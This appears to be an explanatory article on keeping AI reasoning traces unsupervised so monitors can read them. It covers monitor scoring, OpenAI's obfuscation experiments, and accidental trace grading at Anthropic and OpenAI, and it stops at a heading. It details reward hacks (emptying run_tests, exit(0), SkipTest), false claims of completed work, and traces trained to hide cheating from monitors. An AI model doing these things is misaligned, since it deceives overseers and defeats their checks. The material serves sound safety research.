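# Alignment training that leaves a model's reasoning trace unsupervised so that it can be monitored

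## Reasoning traces, monitors and what leaving the trace untouched means

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers or acts. The trace can run to many pages and often sets out the model's plans in ordinary language. Developers monitor it, usually with a second model, to catch misbehaviour that the finished work would not reveal. OpenAI already monitors its frontier models and internal agents in this way (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). The OpenAI/Hugging Face incident is arguably the most serious publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without authorisation. OpenAI said afterwards that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

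If a model is penalised whenever its trace reveals a bad intention, it may learn to keep the intention out of the trace and still misbehave. Several developers therefore try to do their alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as they intend) without supervising the trace. They reward the model's final output, choose its tasks and data carefully, and keep the trace as evidence.

It is uncertain how long reasoning traces will remain good evidence for monitors. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that supervising the reasoning could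 turn out to be better than leaving it unsupervised, even if monitoring suffers.

### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A reasoning model writes its trace first and then its output, which includes the final answer, any messages and any commands to software tools. The model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, and then answers. The same network, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), writes both parts.

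When the model works as an agent, it alternates between reasoning and acting. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes this loop. An ordinary program, called the harness, sends the task to the model, runs any tool commands in the reply, adds the results to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no command. The model can reason before each reply, so a long job leaves many stretches of trace between actions.

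Developers shape this behaviour in two main ways. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which they adjust the model's weights to make each token of a set of finished examples more probable. If the examples contain traces, the model learns to reason in the same way. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) had a stronger model solve 1,800 economic problems, kept the 868 solutions with a correct final answer, and fine-tuned a model on them, including the reasoning.

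Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked solutions. The model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable. DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, learned from two equally weighted scores, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the markers. Neither score directly rewarded long reasoning, but the traces grew longer during training because longer reasoning solved more problems. An outcome reward, meaning a score that depends on the output or its effects and never on the trace, can therefore change the trace a great deal.

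### Reward hacking

Developers cannot directly score whether a model did what they wanted, so they score something measurable that usually goes with it. For coding tasks, they usually score whether the code passes a set of tests. Gui defines reward hacking as earning a high reward without completing the intended task. Training then reinforces the trick just as it would a real solution.

In the coding environment of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the model can overwrite `run_tests`, the function that checks its program. For example, when asked to return the median of a list, the model might write a function that returns the smallest element, then replace the body of `run_tests` with a bare `return`. No tests run, so the attempt appears to succeed until the researchers check it with a separate function that the model cannot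 access. In other attempts from the same experiments, the model printed the test values without comparing them to anything, or wrote wrong tests to match a wrong solution. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists subtler methods, such as returning an object that counts as equal to everything, or ending the program before the tests reach their first check.

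Frontier models still do this. Gui asked a range of current coding models to write 20 hard fixes from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, in a sandbox that had no network access and did not contain the real fixes. Nearly every model searched for the real fix anyway, first in the project's version history, then in the raw storage beneath it, then across the whole disk. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models acquired the habit in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but Gui tested only the finished models and did not observe their training.

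A trace can expose a hack that the output conceals. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI models coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so any attempt that passed the tests must have subverted them. In one trace, the model considered interfering with the clock that timed its program and wrote that "monkey patching time within solution is arguably cheating". In another, it subverted the tests without mentioning it and told the user that it had implemented the fix.

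### Why a trace can be informative

The usual account of why the first kind of trace exists comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, UK AISI and several other organisations. The paper argues that under outcome-based reinforcement learning, developers treat the trace much as they treat the network's internal activations. Nobody grades the trace, so it changes only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. It may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its output, such as an intention to cheat.

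That explains why there is no particular reason to expect the trace to be dishonest. It doesn't explain why the trace should contain anything useful, since the model isn't rewarded for informing a reader either. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that training shapes the text to help the model solve its task, while a monitor uses it for a different purpose. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect the text to be useful to a monitor anyway, which they call necessity and propensity.

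Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, a network design that requires them to write out long chains of reasoning. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. A result computed in a late layer can reach an early layer only through the token the model writes, which enters the first layer on the next step. A chain of serial steps longer than the stack must therefore pass through written text, which acts as working memory. Because models learn from human writing, they use this memory in ordinary language by default. If the most dangerous acts, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or well-concealed sabotage, need long planning, then some of that planning has to appear in the text.

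Propensity is only a model's habit of writing down its intentions when it could act without doing so. Researchers have found phrases as blunt as "Let's hack" in traces. Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far depends on necessity and how much on propensity.

The distinction matters because different developments undermine each. Necessity weakens as models become able to solve harder tasks without writing any reasoning, whether through larger networks or through new designs that let information loop internally. It also gives no protection against harms that take little thought. In one of the OpenAI test sets, the model's tools fail and the only possible misbehaviour is falsely claiming that the job is done. Guan and colleagues found that monitors missed real cases of this, and suggest that such a simple lie probably needs no written reasoning.

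A model's propensity to reason in its trace can disappear without any change in its abilities. A length penalty might remove it, and so might the model's awareness that someone is reading. In cheating experiments by UK AISI, models often did not reason about their cheating in the trace. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write at each step, rarely produced any trace for the action the researchers classed as cheating. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two quantities that roughly match the division between necessity and propensity. No-trace capability relates to necessity, while trace controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning text, relates mostly to propensity. However, a model with fine control could also disguise reasoning that it has to write out.

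Necessity is also only a limited guarantee, because a model may need the trace to solve the task without needing it for the part being monitored. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, demonstrated this with thyroid diagnoses for which the small open model Qwen3-8B needed its trace, since it had less than a 1% chance of being right if it answered immediately. They deleted single facts from the patient's record, sampled a thousand or more new traces, and measured how often the diagnosis changed. The patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field recording a query about thyroxine had influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either fact as a reason.

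The facts missing from the trace mostly affected the answer by biasing the written reasoning about the blood tests along the way. When Bürger and colleagues inserted the missing fact at the point where the reasoning had settled on an answer, they reproduced only about 7% of the effect for the patient's sex and 14% for thyroxine. They expect monitoring to become dependable only where the model must spend many consecutive steps mainly on the property in question. This would presumably include an elaborate plot but not a slight bias. They tested harmless behaviour in models of at most 31 billion parameters, so the hypothesis remains untested for dangerous conduct.

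### What a monitor reads, and how to score it

A monitor is a person or a second model that reads some record of what a model did and flags misbehaviour. Guan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor by what they read. A trace-only monitor sees only the reasoning. An actions-only monitor sees only the tool calls, tool results and final answers. The third kind sees all of these, and is what OpenAI generally uses.

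The performance of monitors that read only the actions shows how well monitoring would work if traces became useless. In the OpenAI tests, monitors that read only the trace did much better than these, and reading both was generally best. Davies and Bearman call the advantage of having the trace over having the actions alone "uplift", and they treat it as the justification for any effort to protect traces. If a readable trace adds nothing to what the actions show, protecting it is not worth a sacrifice elsewhere.

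Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model is cheating. It depends on the monitor as well as the trace. For example, a candid trace in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that doesn't know French. Monitorability also differs from faithfulness, which is the degree to which a trace reflects the model's actual computation. In a later post, the same researchers give the example of a model that does long multiplication and leaves the step 2 × 2 = 4 out of its trace. The trace is incomplete, but any monitor that knows what 2 × 2 is can still follow it.

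To put a number on monitorability, Guan and colleagues use g-mean², which multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of bad runs that the monitor flags) × (share of clean runs that it passes)

Suppose a monitor reads 100 runs in which a model cheated and 100 in which it did not. It flags 80 of the cheating runs and passes 90 of the clean ones. Its score is the product of those two rates, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags runs at random with even odds gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything gets zero because it passes no clean runs.

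The more familiar F1 score, which combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of flags that are correct, would mislead here because it depends on how often a model misbehaves, and models differ in this. On the 200 runs above, the monitor has an F1 of about 0.84. If there were 9,900 clean runs instead of 100, the same monitor would raise 990 false alarms and its F1 would fall to about 0.14, while its g-mean² would stay at 0.72. This makes g-mean² suitable for comparing models, or one model at different stages of training. It is less suitable for deciding whether a monitor is good enough to deploy, because a monitor that catches 72% of bad runs with no false alarms also scores 0.72, and the two monitors are far from equivalent for catching a rare catastrophe.

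Calculating the score requires knowing which runs were bad. The impossible coding tasks are designed so that this is known. For some maths and physics problems, experts listed every known route to the answer, and the monitor must find one of these routes in a correct attempt. These problems yield no reliable clean cases, so the researchers set the second factor to 1.

It is harder to score a monitor on whether a hint influenced an answer, because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks D on a four-option question 25% of the time without a hint, and 85% of the time with a hint that the answer is D. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the D answers. Guan and colleagues therefore give full marks for detection to a monitor that flags at least 71% of the D answers in the hinted runs, and about half marks to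 one that flags 35%. This threshold is lenient because the hint may have caused more of the D answers than that. If the model followed the hint 80% of the time and guessed the rest of the time, the hint caused 94% of them.

### Three meanings of "untouched"

Developers who say they leave the trace alone may mean different things. The loosest standard in common use is that no reward depends on the trace. A stricter one adds that nobody selects training examples by the content of their traces. The strictest is that training applies no gradient to trace tokens. A gradient is the calculation that determines which way to adjust each weight.

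Ordinary outcome-based reinforcement learning meets the loosest standard and never the strictest. Write x for the task, z for the trace, y for the output and π for the probability that the model assigns to a text. If the reward R depends only on the output, the average update to the weights points along

E[ R(y) × ( ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z) ) ]

where E is the average over attempts and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that makes a text more probable. The second term in the inner brackets concerns the output. The first concerns the trace, and the same reward multiplies both. Practical algorithms usually subtract the average score of the attempts at a task, so that a task the model always solves, or always fails, produces no update; the trace term remains whenever scores differ.

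Suppose the model tries the median problem four times. Three honest attempts fail, and in the fourth the model writes that it will empty `run_tests`, does so, and passes. The update makes every token of the fourth attempt more probable, including the sentence announcing the hack. If the model had emptied the function without saying so, the update would have reinforced that behaviour just as much. An outcome reward encourages the model to disclose its plan only where writing the plan down helps it succeed. Guan and colleagues conclude from this, with cautious hope, that without pressure on the style or content of the trace, reinforcement learning gives a model no incentive to hide relevant information, and may even favour mentioning it where that helps to earn the reward.

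Real training pipelines seldom leave the reasoning trace entirely unsupervised. The full version of DeepSeek-R1 fails to meet even the loosest standard. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that its developers added a reward for language consistency because the early traces mixed languages and were hard to read. The reward was meant to make the trace legible and concerns its language, not the intentions expressed in it, but it is still a reward on the trace. A penalty on the length of the reasoning also supervises the trace.

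Selection by content is easier to overlook because it can happen in a data-cleaning step that nobody thinks of as a reward. For the robotics model in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a critic model scored each trace for coherence, repetition and grounding in the image, and the developers discarded low-scoring traces before fine-tuning on the remaining million or so. If such a critic gave low scores to traces that mention cheating, the fine-tuned model would learn from examples that never mention it, even when cheating occurred. Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method for teaching models to reason about written safety rules, includes one round in which training examples are selected partly by the content of their traces. Guan and colleagues cite this as one reason why the boundary around the trace is "porous", even though OpenAI applies no direct pressure on style or content during reinforcement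 learning.

| Training procedure | Reward depends on the trace | Examples selected by trace content | Gradient on trace tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on outcome rewards alone | No | No | Yes |
| Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning in *Reasoning Like an Economist* | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | No | Yes | Yes |
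| Fine-tuning on outputs with the trace left out | No | No | No |

In the 2026 post by Guan and colleagues, OpenAI says it aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure directly" on traces, which leaves room for weak or indirect pressure. To meet the strictest standard during reinforcement learning, a developer would have to remove the trace term from the update. The method would then lose its main benefit, which is that the model learns what kind of reasoning works. Even then, training on the output could change the trace, because the same weights produce both. This effect is known as feedback spillover.

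## What happens when the reasoning trace is rewarded, on purpose or by accident

The rule that no reward should depend on the reasoning trace goes back to *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025), which reported experiments at OpenAI. A monitor caught far more reward hacking when it could read the trace. But when the researchers trained a model with a penalty for traces that the monitor flagged, the model kept hacking and its traces no longer contained anything the monitor would flag.

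### Monitoring a model while it trains

Baker and colleagues monitored a frontier model, from the same family as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, while OpenAI was training it to program. For each task, the model received a small code repository and had to add a feature so that all the unit tests (short programs that each check one piece of the code) would pass. The monitor was GPT-4o, a much weaker programmer than the model. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to check whether the model had edited the tests, skipped them or hardcoded the expected answers.

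Two hacks spread to nearly every training environment. In one, the model called `exit(0)`, and a bug let it leave the environment before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised a `SkipTest` exception from code outside the testing framework, which made the framework skip the tests. In one trace, the model described exiting early as "unnatural" and added that the tests might pass. Both hacks leave a recognisable string in the code, so the researchers could find them with a text search and count how many the monitors had caught.

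| Monitor | What it read | `exit(0)` caught | `SkipTest` caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | Trace, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Trace, actions and outputs | 17% | 6% | 12% |

The extra catches came with few additional false alarms. About 77% of the flags from the monitor that saw the trace matched a case from the text search, against 81% for the monitor that didn't. Both figures are probably too low, because the monitors were looking for any kind of cheating, and a flag on a real hack that the text search missed counts here as a mistake. GPT-4o-mini often gave no verdict. Baker and colleagues suspect that it struggled more with the long prompt than with judging whether there was cheating.

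The 95% applies only to two crude and very common hacks, which people would soon have noticed anyway. The monitor caught `exit(0)` at the same time as the researchers and `SkipTest` a little before they did. It also flagged hacks that worked on a single problem. In one case the model found a compiled copy of the reference solution left in the task, decompiled it and copied the code. In another it wrote a fake local version of pandas, a data-analysis library, and deleted or gutted 19 other files until the tests passed. A text search can't count hacks like these, so the share the monitor missed is unknown, though the researchers had come across few such misses.

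In two published cases where the monitor failed to flag a hack, its output identified the hack but judged it acceptable, once because the model had also written some correct code. Baker and colleagues found monitors less effective against tricks that take no planning, such as a phrase that gets an undeserved high score from a reward model. This fits the argument from necessity, since a model doesn't need to work out such a trick in its reasoning trace.

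### Penalising what the monitor flags

For the training experiment, Baker and colleagues used a less capable model and similar tasks, but deliberately left the tests editable, although the prompt told the model not to edit them. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed all the tests as submitted but failed any of them once the researchers had undone the model's changes. GPT-4o again acted as monitor, but read only the trace. This made the monitor easier to evade, and meant that any fall in its performance had to come from changes in the trace.

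Training rewarded one copy of the model only for passing the tests. This copy cheated more as training went on, and by the halfway point the monitor was catching almost all of the cheating. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, reproduces a trace in which this copy proposes a setup function "that always skips" and then adds it to the code.

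Another copy earned the reward only if it passed the tests and its trace did not trigger the monitor. Throughout training, it solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the unpenalised copy. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating. In the example OpenAI published, the trace contains a long discussion of why a counter called `succession` goes up when it should stay at zero. The only hint of the cheat is a closing remark about fixing the function, "or test adapted to behavior". The model then replaces the line that checks the counter with `pass`, a Python instruction that does nothing.

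The same reward could produce both the improvement and the damage. Suppose that 100 early attempts include 10 honest solutions, 20 hacks announced in the trace and 1 unannounced hack. If only the tests count, hacks receive 21 of the 31 rewards. With the penalty, announced hacks receive none, so honest solutions get 10 of the remaining 11 and training mostly reinforces honest work. But the unannounced hack is rewarded as much as an honest solution, and on a task where no honest attempt succeeds, it is the only behaviour left to reinforce. If it also works on almost every task, its share is likely to grow.

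Baker and colleagues observed roughly this order of events when they used the monitor as a filter. At various points in training, they let each copy attempt a task until an attempt passed the monitor, up to a limit of 32. Early in training, the penalised copy produced more honest solutions than the unpenalised copy and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating began to rise quickly among the penalised copy's accepted attempts, while it stayed low for the unpenalised copy. By midway, though, the unpenalised copy often used all 32 attempts without producing one that passed the monitor.

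Filtering and training use the same verdict in different ways. If a model cheats in a share h of its attempts, and the monitor catches a share r of the cheating and raises no false alarms, then the share of cheating among accepted attempts is

h(1 − r) / (1 − hr)

With h = 0.5 and r = 0.95, this is about 5%. Filtering doesn't change h or r, but training on the verdict changes both. In this experiment, training drove r close to zero, which makes the expression about equal to h, so the monitor has almost no effect.

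A developer who knew the true cheating rate could stop training in time and keep the better model, but nobody knows that rate outside a purpose-built test. A fall in the monitor's alarm rate could mean that the model has become more honest or that its traces have become less informative.

The result may not hold in other settings. A monitor that also read the actions would have had a good chance of noticing that the model had gutted a test. These hacks were also simple enough to carry out without written planning, and Baker and colleagues accept that more elaborate ones may be harder to leave out of the trace, at least for current models. Whether obfuscation learned on one kind of task carries over to others is a separate question, discussed under feedback spillover.

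### The monitorability tax

OpenAI recommended that all frontier model developers avoid strong direct pressure on traces and use even light pressure with extreme caution. A developer who follows this advice may have to release a slightly less capable model or pay for longer reasoning than the task needs. Baker and colleagues call this drawback a monitorability tax.

The tax can be substantial, because training on the trace has real benefits. The penalised copy was better at programming, and short traces cost less to generate than long ones. A company that shows traces to its users also has to keep dangerous material out of them, such as instructions for making a chemical, which the model might consider before refusing a request. This last problem is easy to solve by having a separate model write a summary for users and leaving the original trace alone. Baker and colleagues see no such substitute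 where training on the trace makes the model itself better or cheaper to run.

The recommendation also went against the view of earlier researchers, who had tended to regard process supervision, meaning feedback on a model's individual reasoning steps, as safer than rewarding outcomes, because a model rewarded only for its answers can reach them by bad reasoning. Ought, a research organisation, had even called process supervision "safety by construction". Baker and colleagues argue that rewarding outcomes also has a safety benefit, because it leaves the model free to write anything in the trace. They suggest that developers might still apply process supervision to part of the trace.

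Even OpenAI's procedure put some pressure on traces, because its engineers used the monitor's flags to decide which faulty environments to repair. These repairs remove only the hacks that the monitor detects, so over many rounds training might come to favour hacks that the trace does not reveal. Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this, and the effect would be much weaker than that of a penalty.

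### Which rewards on the trace do harm

Other experiments with rewards on the trace gave mixed results. In some, models learned to obfuscate, while in others their traces stayed readable under pressure that seemed to favour obfuscation. In 2026, safety researchers at Google DeepMind proposed an explanation. They split the reward into two parts:

R(z, y) = R_out(y) + R_trace(z)

R_out depends only on the output, so it shapes the computation the model uses to produce a good output. R_trace shapes the wording of the trace, because it depends only on that text. Whether the trace stays informative depends on whether the same text can both describe that computation and score well on R_trace.

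The two parts of the reward are in conflict if no text can both state the reasoning that earns the output reward and score well on the trace reward. OpenAI's experiment is the standard case, because the tests rewarded cheating while the monitor penalised any text that mentioned it. The parts are unrelated, or "orthogonal" in the researchers' terms, if some text can do both. For example, a reward for writing entirely in capitals doesn't stop a model from writing in capitals that it will hack the tests. The parts are aligned if a model can only produce a high-scoring trace by doing computation that also improves its output. Rewarding sound steps in a mathematical argument is meant to work this way, and it may even make the trace more useful to a monitor.

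The framework assumes that current models have a strong tendency to write down the critical steps of a difficult problem, and it predicts when training will overcome that tendency.

The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks. In one, a model follows a series of coin flips and reports the final state, while a monitor looks for reasoning about the coin. In the other, a model puts a backdoor into some code, while a monitor looks for reasoning about the backdoor. The researchers classified several pairs of rewards, then trained models on each pair, sometimes by updating the weights and sometimes by in-context reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from feedback in its prompt. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the unrelated and aligned ones. In the coin task, one conflicting reward penalized length, and the model used abbreviations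 so terse that a reader could no longer tell which state of the coin they referred to.

Conflicting rewards were also consistently harder to optimise. The framework can therefore explain the earlier disagreement in two ways. Some studies may have used rewards that didn't conflict, so training put no pressure on the traces to change. Others may have used conflicting rewards but trained too little to overcome the model's tendency to reason openly. A short experiment that finds no obfuscation is therefore weak evidence about a long training run.

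The classification depends on the environment as well as on the penalty. Suppose a developer penalises traces that mention cheating. If the tests are sound, only an honest solution can earn R_out, and a trace that describes one incurs no penalty. If an undiscovered bug lets a cheating solution pass, the same penalty conflicts with R_out. To classify the penalty correctly, the developer would need to know which environments can be hacked, and a large part of the monitor's purpose is to find that out. The framework also doesn't predict when a conflict will start to cause harm. The rewards in OpenAI's experiment were in conflict from the beginning, yet the penalty did only good for the first quarter of training.

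### Keeping the trace away from the grader

A developer can avoid the question of conflict by making R_trace zero. To do this, the training software deletes all reasoning from the transcript, including reasoning between tool calls, before sending it to the grader, which is the program or model that scores each attempt. The grader is trace-blind because it sees only the messages, actions and final answer. Its score still affects the trace, as any outcome reward does, but nothing written in the trace can directly change the score.

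Deleting the trace before grading matters most when the grader is a language model. A program that only runs unit tests gives the same result whatever the trace contains. A language model that grades the whole transcript against a set of criteria may well mark an attempt down because the trace contains a plan to cheat, even if its instructions don't tell it to judge the reasoning. It would then act much like the monitor in OpenAI's experiment, even though the developer never chose to apply a penalty.

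The requirement that the reward not depend on the trace can be written as R(z, y) = R(z′, y) for any two traces z and z′. To test this, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique from an AI safety research organisation, recommends taking random attempts, changing only the trace, and scoring them again. When a model does the grading, its scores vary a little between runs, but an automated check can look for differences larger than that variation.

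A simpler method is to read what the grader receives. If 8% of attempts expose the trace to the grader, a random sample of 100 attempts has a 99.98% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 1%, and an inspector would have to read about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding one. Rare faults therefore need an automatic check, or closer inspection of the stages of training that matter most.

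### Accidental grading at Anthropic

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their graders had received reasoning traces as input. Anthropic's alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the trace in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected episodes involved operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the reward code included a preference model, which scores responses by how people are likely to rate them. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

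According to readers' comments under *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, this accidental training also affected later models, in 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8.

Redwood points to a separate, earlier error in the training of Opus 4.6. The error exposed the trace in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the traces of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

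Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had affected the model's ability to keep secrets. It tests this ability partly with SHADE-Arena, where a model must complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. In transcripts with long traces, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. The rise could come from the grading error, the model's greater general ability or something else in its training. Separating these causes would require training a second Mythos Preview without the error.

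The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. According to a comment under the critique, which cites Anthropic's system card, the large reduction in exposed episodes did not significantly change hidden-task success in SHADE-Arena or results on Guan and colleagues' monitorability tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes the model's written reasoning as a good reflection of what it goes on to do. This is mildly reassuring about the 7.8%. But the two models differ in other ways, and Opus 4.8 may have inherited habits from its predecessors, because Anthropic starts its models off with supervised training on transcripts from earlier ones.

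Another commenter doubted that the error could have had any effect, arguing that a grader for office work or science problems checks whether the task is complete, so the trace wouldn't change the score. Someone replied that a model used as a grader often applies broader standards of conduct too, and would give a lower score to an attempt if the trace showed an intention to cheat. Anthropic's mention of preference models supports the reply for at least some of the episodes, but doesn't establish how often the trace changed a score.

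Redwood mainly criticizes Anthropic's procedures, arguing that the first error in training Opus 4.6 should have led to a process that prevented the next one. It guesses that many teams were building environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the trace by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger fault in a few hours, and that a reasonably dependable check would have taken one person about two weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, but the sampling calculation supports the claim that a fault in 8% of episodes was easy to find.

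Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report relies little on trace monitoring, so protecting traces was not a priority for the company, and it does not consider the errors typical of Anthropic's safety work. It is concerned about what similar mistakes would mean for more capable models. A developer's safety tests are informative only if training has not shaped the model to pass them. If a company can't be sure which of its measurements have leaked into training, the results may give it false confidence. Redwood expects such leaks to become more likely as AI systems take over more of the development work.

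In the same critique, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently managing to keep its traces out of training.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI

OpenAI then found that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built a system to detect automatically whether a grader had access to traces, and when it ran the system on past training runs, it found that graders had been given traces during the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. Before publishing its findings, OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, which responded with *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

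OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability, and offered three kinds of evidence. First, it compared the scores of a grader that could see the trace with those of a grader that could not. The two agreed about as often as two trace-blind graders with slightly different prompts. Second, it tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training and found that the score stayed fairly constant. It also repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Third, it ran experiments in which graders deliberately rewarded some property of the trace, such as sounding more confident. The amounts of training it tried did not noticeably change those properties, even though all but one of the experiments affected more samples than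 the exposure had in any released model.

Redwood Research broadly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery had raised about deploying these models. A large and general loss of monitorability would have shown up in the tests, so the remaining concern is about a small or specific effect.

The comparison of graders, for example, could miss a small effect. Redwood suggests that two trace-blind graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could not rule out that seeing the trace changed 1% of the scores. That would be a slight pressure in a short experiment, but frontier training runs are enormous. The true scale is a commercial secret, but if the whole run came to ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks even that could exceed the amount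 of training in almost all published research on how quickly traces deteriorate.

A monitorability score could also miss a narrow change. Redwood imagines that the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and that the grader penalizes only those attempts. They would make up 15 in every million attempts in the run (the review says 150 because of a misplaced decimal point). Over time the model might stop mentioning the goal but still reason openly about everything else, so the score would not change. OpenAI told Redwood that it considered this unlikely but could not share its reasons. Redwood puts the chance that training suppressed something like this at about 3%. Its reviewer would like OpenAI to repeat the deliberate-grading experiments on properties like this one, since different features of a trace may respond to training at very different speeds.

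In Redwood's scenario, monitoring might still catch complicated harmful actions, because a model that had learned not to mention a goal would probably still have to reason about such actions in its trace. But the developer would lose an early warning that the model had the goal. The model might also act on the goal in small ways that need no written reasoning, and later models trained on its outputs might inherit the problem.

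Trace controllability is a model's ability to steer its reasoning trace when told to. OpenAI first reported this measure for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes reasoning models as failing at it almost universally. A model that cannot steer its trace on instruction is less likely to be able to disguise it on purpose. But suppression of the kind Redwood describes would not need deliberate control, because training would have made certain sentences less probable.

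The strength of OpenAI's case depends partly on how much one trusts the company. Redwood found the case reasonable if the missing details are favourable, somewhat weaker if one ignores claims that OpenAI did not support publicly, and unconvincing if OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure readers. OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions by adding information before publication, which counts in its favour.

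Redwood warns against focusing too much on accidental grading. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, which can pass on uninformative habits of reasoning, and ordinary rewards on the output can also change the trace. Redwood thinks either could plausibly have affected monitorability more than the small share of training in which graders saw traces. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks Claude models write noticeably less of their reasoning in the trace than OpenAI's models do, and he guesses that Anthropic's grading errors are not the main reason. Claude models sometimes think in the output and don't distinguish sharply between it and the trace, so rewards meant for the output may also have shaped the trace.

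## How rewards on outputs still change the reasoning trace

Training on a grader's scores can change a model's reasoning trace even when the grader cannot see the trace. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) penalised models for certain statements in their output. The statements disappeared from the reasoning traces as well, although no reward or penalty depended on the trace. In two of the three test environments, the models kept doing what they no longer mentioned. This effect, called feedback spillover, matters most to developers who followed OpenAI's advice not to train on traces, because training against an output-only monitor was supposed to be the safe alternative.

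### How a trace-blind reward reaches the trace

The update formula for outcome rewards comes from maximising the average reward. With task x, trace z and output y, that average is

J = Σ π(z | x) π(y | x, z) R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible traces and outputs. Training moves the weights in the direction ∇J, in which J rises fastest. R(y) doesn't depend on the weights, so only the two probabilities contribute. The gradient of any probability p is p × ∇ log p, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

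∇J = E[ R(y) × ( ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z) ) ]

The trace term is easier to interpret after averaging over the outputs. Let Q(z) be the average reward of the outputs that the model writes after the trace z. The trace term then equals

E[ Q(z) × ∇ log π(z | x) ]

A grader that read every trace and gave it the score Q(z) would produce the same average update. Deleting the trace before grading ensures that R(y) does not depend on the trace's contents, but Q(z) can still depend on them. Q(z) varies between traces whenever the reasoning affects the output's score, and reasoning that never affected the score would be useless for the task.

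### Traces that lead to well-scored outputs

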